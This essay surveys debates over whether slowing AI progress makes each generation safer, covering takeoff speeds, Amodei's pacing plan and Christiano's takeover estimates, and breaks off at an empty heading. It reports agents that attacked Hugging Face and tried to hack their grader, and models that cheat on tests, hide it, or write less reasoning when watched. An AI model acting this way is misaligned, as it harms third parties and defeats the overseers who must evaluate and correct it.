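# Does the speed of AI progress affect how safe each new generation of AI will be?

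## The question and the terms it needs

AI companies now release more capable systems every few months. Researchers, executives and governments disagree about whether that pace affects how safe the systems are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and in 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause in the largest AI experiments. The question became central to AI policy in September 2026, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and he asked his own industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump disagreed.

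The case for slowing down depends on four claims. Today's systems could not cause a catastrophe even if they pursued goals that nobody gave them. AI capability is growing quickly. Some later generation will therefore be able to cause a catastrophe, though nobody can say which one. How safe that generation is depends on how much its developers learned from the weaker systems before it. If these claims are true and learning takes calendar time, fast progress is dangerous because it shortens the period in which developers can learn from mistakes that cannot yet cause a catastrophe.

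Amodei gives two reasons for his call. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second is an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) when the swarm attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked for the attack, and it had nothing to do with the agents' task. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. But Amodei writes that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment "could have caused catastrophic damage". He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars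 in damage.

The example separates misalignment from capability, which people tend to merge when they talk about "dangerous AI". Misalignment is a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, and capability is what the model can get done. A badly misaligned model that can do very little is a nuisance. The danger threshold is the level of capability above which a model could cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned or someone deliberately misuses it.

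Nobody knows where that threshold lies. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks it may be close. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully. Both differences concern the agents' goals rather than their capabilities, which casts some doubt on the claim that present systems are harmless because they are weak.

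The threshold can also move, since a swarm that could seize a badly patched internet might fail against a well-defended one. This fits Amodei's (2026) argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with fixed odds.

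The answer depends mostly on the last of the four claims, about learning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in November that the speed of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If risk rises with capability at all, few people would dispute this, because developers who reach dangerous models sooner also bring the danger sooner. It is harder to know whether a model with the same capability would be safer if its developers reached it in 2029 instead of 2027.

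Amodei thinks more time would help, but only because researchers now have useful models to study. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. He compares research on those models' alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On this account, the value of a month's delay depends on what researchers can learn in that month from the models they have.

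### Timeline and takeoff

In this debate, "slow" and "fast" can describe either a timeline or a takeoff, and people who mix up the two can appear to agree when they do not. A timeline is how long AI will take to reach a stated level of capability. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level capability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years, and a fast one lasts months or less.

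The usual milestone for a timeline is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines it as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. (The study comes from the research organisation RAND and says that language models drafted most of its text under human direction.) Bostrom measured takeoff from AGI to superintelligence. Both terms are vague, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, proposes a more concrete measure in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each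 calendar year.

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described four possible combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff.

In Cotra's sketch of the classic fast view, which combines a short timeline with a fast takeoff, AI automates all of AI research in 2028. Each model builds a better one, and within months the result is vastly superhuman, while factories and streets look much as they did the year before. Weeks or even days later, the AI is producing technology that would have taken people centuries. Some forecasters give earlier dates. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects superintelligence next year. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government arrives within a year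 if progress isn't slowed.

*Short timeline, slow takeoff.* Automated science again arrives in 2028, but better software alone does not get AI very far. Robots also have to build chip factories and run the machines inside them before the cycle of self-improvement can start, and this takes years. People outside the AI companies see the physical economy changing before the fully automated scientist exists. The takeoff is slow only in relative terms, since Planned Obsolescence still describes the world becoming unrecognisable within years.

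In the *long timeline, fast takeoff* scenario, present methods stall and nothing reaches human level for fifteen years. Companies keep building data centres for other purposes. In 2042 a small group finds the missing idea, runs it on this existing hardware, and goes from human-level AI to far beyond it in a few weeks. Such hardware is called a compute overhang, meaning computing power that exists but that nobody yet uses for training. The stall draws on the views of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, who argues that language models cannot reach human level without a different design. Sarma and colleagues cite his estimate of "several years if not a decade", with a long tail beyond that. His forecast does not include the sudden jump.

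In a scenario with a *long timeline and slow takeoff*, AI takes over the last office jobs around 2040. Robots follow one industry at a time, and by the time a model can run a national power grid, engineers have worked with its predecessors for ten years. The AI researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which matches the long timeline. But he also sees about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent, as Patel reports.

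Someone can predict that AGI is two years away without taking a position on takeoff. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect AGI very soon but think AI will take a very long time after that to transform the physical world.

The two speeds are also connected, though there are reasonable arguments for opposite connections. Cotra notes that anyone who expects a slow takeoff should probably expect a longer wait for the first milestone, since whatever makes AI research hard to automate delays both. Altman (2023), in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, considered shorter timelines more likely to lead to a slower takeoff, because starting early leaves less hardware unused. They can both be right, because Cotra's remark is about what to expect given one's beliefs about the technology, while Altman's is about the effect of choosing to start sooner.

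The difference matters for safety research because researchers have only weak models to study before takeoff, but have models close to the dangerous ones during it. In 2023, Amodei thought time with weak models was nearly worthless. He proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains without stopping them, for what he calls "this most treacherous stretch of the journey".

### Generations and "current systems"

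A generation is one round of frontier models, from the training of a new model to the training of the stronger one that replaces it. A frontier model is at or near the highest capability reached so far, whether or not the public can use it.

That last condition matters more than it used to. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, which described three unreleased models that the company was using internally. METR called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, their training finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October, so the oldest had gone unreleased for at least three months. *AI #195*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among the newest models that outsiders could use that month. Members of the public mean these models when they say "current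 systems", but a developer may mean one that nobody outside the company has heard of.

The argument's first step, the claim that today's systems could not cause a catastrophe, therefore has to be true of internal models as well, and outsiders have little means of checking it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Models can also be dangerous before they are released, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

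It also changes what people see when they judge the pace. With only the public models in view, one could argue that progress made a single jump and then went on at its old rate, writes Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With the internal models added, the acceleration is hard to miss. (RSI is recursive self-improvement: AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research faster.)

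The length of a generation is partly a developer's choice. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it work on the next model's capabilities. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, to keep a model from developing its own successor without human involvement. He also wants compulsory risk assessments for training and internal use as well as for commercial release. When training runs finish a month or two apart, a 14-day wait is a noticeable but short delay.

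### State hazard and step hazard

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* draws a distinction that helps explain why slowing down can both help and harm safety. Some risks come from being in a certain situation, and they add up for as long as it lasts. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the standard example of an asteroid strike, since an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Other risks come from moving into a new situation, and their total does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

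In AI, a state hazard is a risk that adds up for as long as models of a given capability are in the world. For example, each month that criminals have access to models that can break into computer networks is another month of possible attacks. A step hazard is a risk that comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Suppose a flaw in a model's goals stays hidden until some generation is strong enough to act on it. If that generation arrives in twelve months instead of six, it will still have the flaw unless someone used the extra six months to find it.

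Slowing down therefore automatically affects state hazard, because it lengthens exposure to existing models and postpones exposure to stronger ones. It reduces step hazard only if people use the extra time. Amodei accepts this condition when he writes that the industry must use the time it gains wisely. According to the EA Forum entry, there is no presumption for or against prolonging the transition for step risks.

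The timing of a delay also matters. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano, who fears that if a company built very powerful AI and then held back its deployment for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system would leak or that someone would steal it. The delay itself would create this state hazard. This is one reason Christiano would rather pause progress on algorithms now, until companies can protect their models and research secrets, than try to slow down later, when companies would be holding far more dangerous systems.

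According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, Bostrom thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable because he judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI. The notes add that delay could harm people alive today, who are at risk of dying within the century and might be saved by advanced technology. Bostrom was considering a wait in a world without advanced AI. Models can now attack companies without being asked to, so his low estimate of the state risks can't be assumed to hold for a wait that begins in 2026.

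### The four views

Amodei and others who favour pacing think slower progress makes each generation safer. In a 2023 essay, Altman preferred an early start followed by slow progress. A more pessimistic school thinks no pace is safe until someone has found a reliable way to give a model the goals its developers intend. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the danger depends more on how people adopt AI than on how capable it is. The four camps disagree about how fast capability is growing, whether one generation's safety is evidence that the next will be safe, and whether extra months make AI safer. They also disagree about how much the record of past technological forecasts should count against predictions that sound like science fiction.

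## The view that slower progress makes each generation safer

People who favour slower progress think that developers can learn how to make the next models safe by studying today's, if there is time to do so. Cotton-Barratt and Ord made an early version of this argument in a short note for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. They thought a slow takeoff was more likely to end well than a fast one.

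Nobody knew then what form advanced AI would take, so safety research might prove useless by the time anyone needed it. In a slow takeoff, researchers could see what form AI was taking and aim their work at it, which the authors thought could make that work several times more valuable. They also expected concern to spread as people saw the problem coming, and society might then put in hundreds of times more work. Competitors would have time to catch up too, so several developers would probably share the power that AI brings, though the authors weren't sure this would be good.

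They concluded that people should push for a slow takeoff where they can, but that safety researchers should prepare for a fast one, because so little other work would get done in that case. They even suggested preferring AI modelled on the brain, which would be harder to understand and so might be worse at improving itself.

### What developers could do with the time

In the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that the basic requirement is for people to have enough time at each stage of AI development to make sure that the AIs they build in the next stage won't destroy humanity. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, but the essay gives only his own views.

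Models now do much of the work of building their successors, which makes this requirement harder to meet. Suppose a model has learned to cheat on its tests and hide it. If it starts research the day its training ends, it may write training code and grade practice tasks for the next model before anyone notices the fault. The next model could then learn to cheat too, because its grader rewards cheating. If the company studies the first model for two months before using it, it might find the fault while only one model has it. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that once systems can fully build their own successors, how people secure, monitor and shape them becomes much more important.

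More time doesn't guarantee that developers will find the fault. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. When the testers told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A delay might have let the testers invent tests that Astra couldn't recognise, but running the same tests for longer would have achieved little.

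Some research also has to happen in sequence. To find out whether a new training method removes a fault, a team has to train a model with it, test the model, and work out what went wrong before designing the next attempt. Suppose each round takes two months and a reliable fix takes six rounds. Fifty teams can try fifty ideas in parallel, but each team still needs a year. If the next generation arrives after six months, each team will have finished only three rounds. Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave this point less weight than the number of extra researchers, though they noted that a slower takeoff would allow more sequential work and more parallel work.

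AI can shorten the rounds too, and Carlsmith thinks automated safety research would help a lot. If AI speeds up safety research and capability research equally, each generation gets as many rounds as before in less time. The argument for slowing down is stronger if capability research speeds up more than safety research. That seems plausible, since it is easier to check whether a model scores higher on a test than whether it is honest.

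Slower progress could also let faults appear while they can do little damage. In an interview that Reed summarises, the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving points out that developers notice and try again when an experiment produces a weak model, but the result may be irreversible if it produces a badly misaligned one. Developers who move in small steps are more likely to first encounter alignment failures in models too weak to do permanent harm, as OpenAI did in July.

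But slowing down doesn't necessarily make the steps smaller. A company that waits a year and then trains a vastly more capable model has still taken one large step. Automating AI research could also make the steps larger. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, the speaker guessed that better software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years, and that fully automating AI research might speed up software progress tenfold. Diminishing returns or the cost of experiments might prevent this, but if they don't, the speedup could come just as extremely dangerous capabilities first appear.

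Governments also need time to respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature that took two years to pass a law would have spent half of that period doing so.

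### The Pacing the Frontier statement

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the AI companies were making this argument. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the suggestion was a genuine call to slow down.

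*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published a month later, is a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. They say that leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

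The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone could sign while thinking the present pace is fine, so the signatures are good evidence that insiders want a way to slow AI progress and weaker evidence that they want to use it now. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a similar reading by the AI safety writer Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting on a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

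Some signatories added personal comments that go further. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expects companies to release new models every couple of weeks that significantly raise the consequences of misuse and misalignment, and fears that the margin for error will become very small. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wants companies and countries to coordinate to slow the race. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, supports the idea but warns that it works only internationally and could make things worse if implemented badly.

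### Amodei's change of mind

In September Amodei went beyond the statement and asked the companies to slow down. He still thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not yet cheat or hack well enough for researchers to study how this happens.

He says he changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building AI and the July attack. He fears that AI's role in its own development could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. In the attack, he was struck by the behaviour of the group, which he describes as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves so that the others could succeed. He thinks it would be a mistake to blame OpenAI alone, because similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wants every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

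He fears that AI in the next 6 to 12 months could have both the misalignment seen in July and the capabilities that faster progress may bring. He expects the possible damage to keep growing after that if companies don't add safeguards. The forecast would be wrong if companies fixed the misalignment in time, or if defenders secured the internet faster than agents learned to attack it. He calls this a worry and gives no probability.

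The claim that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk is also a judgment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would use the time to run the companies' operations better, align models with human values, understand what happens inside them, and test them. A year probably wouldn't help equally with all four. A company can fix a known security hole in days, but nobody knows how long it will take to read a model's goals from its internal workings.

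Zvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts that careful work can make the risks very small. Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely, but Zvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out.

The September plan has three steps, which Amodei says need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help judge the training process as well as the finished model. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments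 would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that these can be verified.

In November Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of AI self-improvement and regulate the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes people can build it safely. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined.

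Amodei also concedes that Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry conflicts with slowing down, because being ahead accelerates the field. He wants the company to lead because rivals copy a leader's safety practices more readily.

### The waiting period

Amodei's most concrete proposal for slowing self-improvement is a wait between training a model and using it to build better ones. Without a wait, a new model can start research on its successor immediately. If it is better at research than the previous model, the successor arrives sooner, and the one after that sooner still. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction under control. Under the law he proposes, a qualified agency could extend the wait beyond the basic 60 to 90 days.

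Anthropic's own 14-day delay applies to each new model that advances the frontier, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, so researchers can use those two weeks to study the model and apply it to safety problems. Amodei says the company may lengthen the delay over time, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. He thinks even a limited delay is enough to keep a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

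A required wait before each new generation slows a runaway process much more than it slows ordinary progress. Suppose a model needs 90 days to produce its successor. A 14-day wait makes each generation take about 16 percent longer, and a 90-day wait doubles the time. If automated research cuts the 90 days to 10, a 14-day wait raises the total from 10 days to 24, and a 90-day wait raises it to 100. However fast the research becomes, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait allows at most about 26.

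This calculation overstates the effect of Anthropic's rule because it assumes that all work on the next model stops during the two-week wait. Anthropic's staff and older models can continue that work, so the company loses only the extra progress that the newest model would have made.

It is also unclear how much anyone can learn about a model in 14 days. But a company has a strong reason not to wait much longer unless its competitors do too. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A 90-day wait could therefore use up most of the leader's advantage.

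The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* raises a different objection, that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work, when the same experiment can serve both. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better researcher. Amodei answers doubts like this by pointing to the embedded evaluators, who are supposed to make any pacing commitment verifiable. Zvi writes that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access the companies had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

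A legally required wait would need a regulator, and Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, sees the regulator as the plan's weak point. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano wants AI development to slow down right away, largely so that developers can slow it down again later. He made his case in the Hinton Lectures in November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*, 2026). He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with a person as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military.

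In a text published with Wiblin, Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as quickly as they can and in the easiest way. He stresses that he has no quantitative model and that any number is a subjective opinion. He hopes the real probability is much lower, since he doesn't expect developers to take the fastest path, but he thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

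The coin-flip estimate doesn't show how much of the risk comes from speed, because the path he describes is careless as well as fast. A company could move quickly while spending heavily on safety, and a slower one might not use the extra time well. His other estimates are lower. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In the November podcast that Zvi discusses, he said the one-year risk was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers proceed at full speed without precautions that slow them down.

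He expects trouble because of how companies train models. Training rewards high scores, so models come to pursue them, increasingly by cheating, lying and manipulating people. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that models already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator seems to be looking for. According to BetaKit (2026), he also thinks people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to check other AI. He sees no evidence that progress will slow on its own within the next four years.

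A company that waits until the middle of an intelligence explosion to slow down may therefore not notice that anything is wrong. Even if it does, stopping may be too risky, because thieves could steal the model while the company holds it back. Christiano would probably slow down now, and use the time to build the security, governance and risk management that would let companies slow down later, when it matters most. His third lecture covers such measures, including transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. He and Amodei would do many of the same things with the time, but Amodei puts more emphasis on making the models themselves safe.

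Irving also thinks AI progress should slow down now. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he proposes temporary pauses near particularly dangerous training runs, so that companies can move resources from capabilities to safety. Governments could then agree on longer slowdowns, and meanwhile each could invest in defences against biological, cyber and persuasion risks. He thinks that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially. He isn't very worried about the economic cost, because people are far from making full use of the models they have. Rodriguez also argues that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use the existing ones and researchers could still study them.

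### Upheaval and more developers

A slower takeoff also has dangers, because it means more years in which AI is powerful enough to transform society but not yet to take it over. During those years, AI might put large numbers of people out of work, and mass unemployment has often led to unrest. Governments dealing with unrest have less attention for AI safety, and the safety rules they wrote beforehand may no longer fit. Institutions would therefore spend some of the time they gained on problems that AI had caused.

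People might also get used to the danger. Each year without a catastrophe makes the next warning easier to dismiss. A society that runs its power grids and hospitals with AI will also be reluctant to switch it off. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, by contrast, thought a visible problem could win at least as much support as climate change.

The events of 2026 partly support them. Two thirds of Americans now think AI is moving too fast, according to Rodriguez, and many of the people building it agree. But public concern has not yet persuaded the governments that matter most. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

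More developers might also reach the dangerous stage. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. Now suppose slower progress halves each developer's risk but lets twenty developers reach that stage. The chance becomes 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 percent, so the overall risk is almost unchanged.

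The calculation treats any single failure as fatal, which may be too pessimistic. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a world with several strong developers would be less vulnerable to one system turning on its makers, and would stay closer to the present balance of power. If the other developers' systems could contain the one that failed, having more developers might reduce the risk.

Amodei's version of pacing avoids some of these problems because he would slow down the leading companies rather than wait for the whole field to mature. The number of developers at the frontier would then depend on whether the companies behind the leaders also had to wait. He estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so a few 90-day waits for American companies alone could erase that lead.

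## The view that starting early and progressing slowly is safest

Amodei wants to slow down now that models are powerful. In 2023 Altman also wanted slow progress through the most dangerous period, but he thought it would come from reaching that period early. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI considered a short timeline with a slow takeoff the safest combination of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoffs. He thought an early start would make it easier for companies to coordinate and would leave less unused computing power to feed a sudden takeoff. A slow takeoff would then give people time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

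He also wrote in the same essay that the most advanced projects might at some point have to limit how fast they increase their computing power, and that slowing down together at critical moments would probably be important. He expected the final stages to go quickly even if takeoff began slowly. Later that year, he and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year.

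### How the argument works

Altman stated the argument in one sentence, and Hadshar and Lieberum (2023) tried to develop it in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. Neither worked at OpenAI, and neither fully accepted the argument. They grant that a long timeline with a slow takeoff would be safer still, since people would have just as much time during takeoff and more time before it, but they claim that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely.

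Proponents of this view want takeoff to be slow and without sudden jumps. Avoiding jumps matters because developers will probably use each generation of models to help align the next, which works best if the gap between the two is small.

They expected a slower takeoff after an early start for two reasons, coordination and the compute overhang. Coordination seemed easier in 2023 because there were only a handful of frontier companies, all of them Western, and most took the risk from AI seriously. Training also needed so much hardware that it was obvious who was doing it. Later there might be more companies, including Chinese ones and less cautious ones. This reason is much weaker now. Chinese models are close behind American ones, by Amodei's estimate, and the companies still have no agreed limit on capability.

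The argument also holds only if a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Suppose an early start costs 12 months of preparation but makes takeoff 6 months longer. If researchers learn three times as much per month during takeoff, those 6 months are worth 18 earlier ones, so starting early is better. If they learn only one and a half times as much, the 6 months are worth 9, and it would have been better to wait. Nobody has measured the actual ratio. Hadshar and Lieberum think takeoff months are worth more for regulation too, because governments tend to respond to things that have already happened.

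Finally, this view depends on there being a safe way through an early takeoff. Hadshar and Lieberum suggest that a test might reveal dangerous abilities in time for the leading companies to slow down together, or that AI assistants might do much of the alignment research. They say they understand this part least, because it depends mostly on how hard alignment is.

### The compute overhang

Suppose the largest training run today uses one unit of computing power, and the amount a developer can afford doubles every year. Governments then ban larger runs for four years. Developers would otherwise have trained models with 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, a year apart. Instead, they have only the 1-unit model until the ban ends, and then somebody trains a 16-unit model.

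Both worlds have a 16-unit model in year four. But in the world without a ban, researchers have already studied the 2-, 4- and 8-unit models. If the danger threshold lies at 8 units, the world with the ban crosses it in a single step from 1 unit to 16, with no experience of the models in between. The ban does delay the crossing by a year, from year three to year four.

Training runs would jump in size after a ban only if chips kept improving and factories kept expanding while their biggest customers were banned from larger runs. If the affordable amount of compute grew by only 20 percent a year during the ban, the first run afterwards would use about 2 units, and there would be no jump. *Against argument from overhang risk*, a forum post written in August 2023, makes this point about every input. A pause would also reduce investment in research and infrastructure, and fewer people would enter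 the field.

A commenter on the post disagreed. He estimated that after a three-year pause, chips would be 64 times better, algorithms would be 64 times more efficient, and companies would spend 8 times as much, so the first training run afterward could be about 32,000 times larger. He assumes that the pause would hardly slow anything except the largest runs. That is too strong, but he is right that people would still want chips for computer games and for running existing models. The size of the jump therefore depends on what the pause covers. A ban on large training runs alone would let better algorithms accumulate along with chips. Christiano's proposal to pause progress on algorithms would prevent some of that buildup.

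The ban also has to end suddenly and completely. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger points out that regulation rarely ends this way. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced the ban the following year.

And developers have to put all 16 units into a single run as soon as they can. They might prefer to train a 4-unit model first, to see whether their methods still work at that size. Investors may want this too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they would rather pay for a series of tenfold increases than a thousandfold increase that might fail. But a rival willing to skip the intermediate step would pressure everyone else to skip it too.

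Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case where an outside event stopped a technology's progress while its inputs kept improving, and the technology then caught up. The closest he found was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted record attempts in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very rapid progress followed, though the record never quite returned to its old trend. A reader replied on AI Impacts that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. If that is right, cars are a poor guide to AI. Still, Heninger's search makes it hard to treat a jump as the normal result of a pause.

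The size of the overhang depends on the length of the pause. If affordable computing power doubles every year, a four-year ban builds up a sixteenfold overhang, but Anthropic's six-week delay builds up only about 8 percent, and its 14-day wait less than 3 percent. The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a long ban that ends all at once, but a weak one to the short waits Amodei has proposed so far.

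### What has happened to computing power since 2023

Some readers of Altman's essay thought he had the overhang backwards. In the forum thread *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one pointed out that companies in 2023 could still increase their training runs enormously. If AGI arrived before they had done so, they would have a lot of room to expand suddenly, so the overhang was already large. Another reader thought Altman meant that after a ten-year delay, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Both can be true, in which case it matters which overhang grows faster.

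The amount of hardware has grown very quickly. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips, and by the start of 2025 it had around 500,000, many of them probably faster. Yet it used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain its predecessor. (Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text.) Continuing the earlier growth in pretraining with GPT-5 would probably have taken about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and the company needed them for experiments and serving users.

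Those chips were in use, so they weren't an overhang in the strict sense. But a company that had just built an AI able to do research could take chips away from its customers and run thousands of copies of the AI on them. The hardware that matters for a takeoff is whatever a developer could redirect at short notice, and there is much more of it now than in 2023.

Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that putting more into pretraining can make a model much better at predicting text. They show log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes how the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell enormously by GPT-6.2. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term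 investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

That looks a little like the jump in the invented example, although there was no ban. The resemblance is limited because OpenAI's models improved a lot in those three years through later stages of training. Zvi also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is partly a measurement artefact. But if the figures are roughly right, starting early did not guarantee smooth progress.

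Starting early may even have made the overhang larger, because the success of ChatGPT helped persuade investors to pay for far more chips. The early start therefore brought forward the hardware as well as the models, whereas Altman assumes that hardware would grow at the same pace anyway and that developers who start early would have fewer chips to use.

### Other objections

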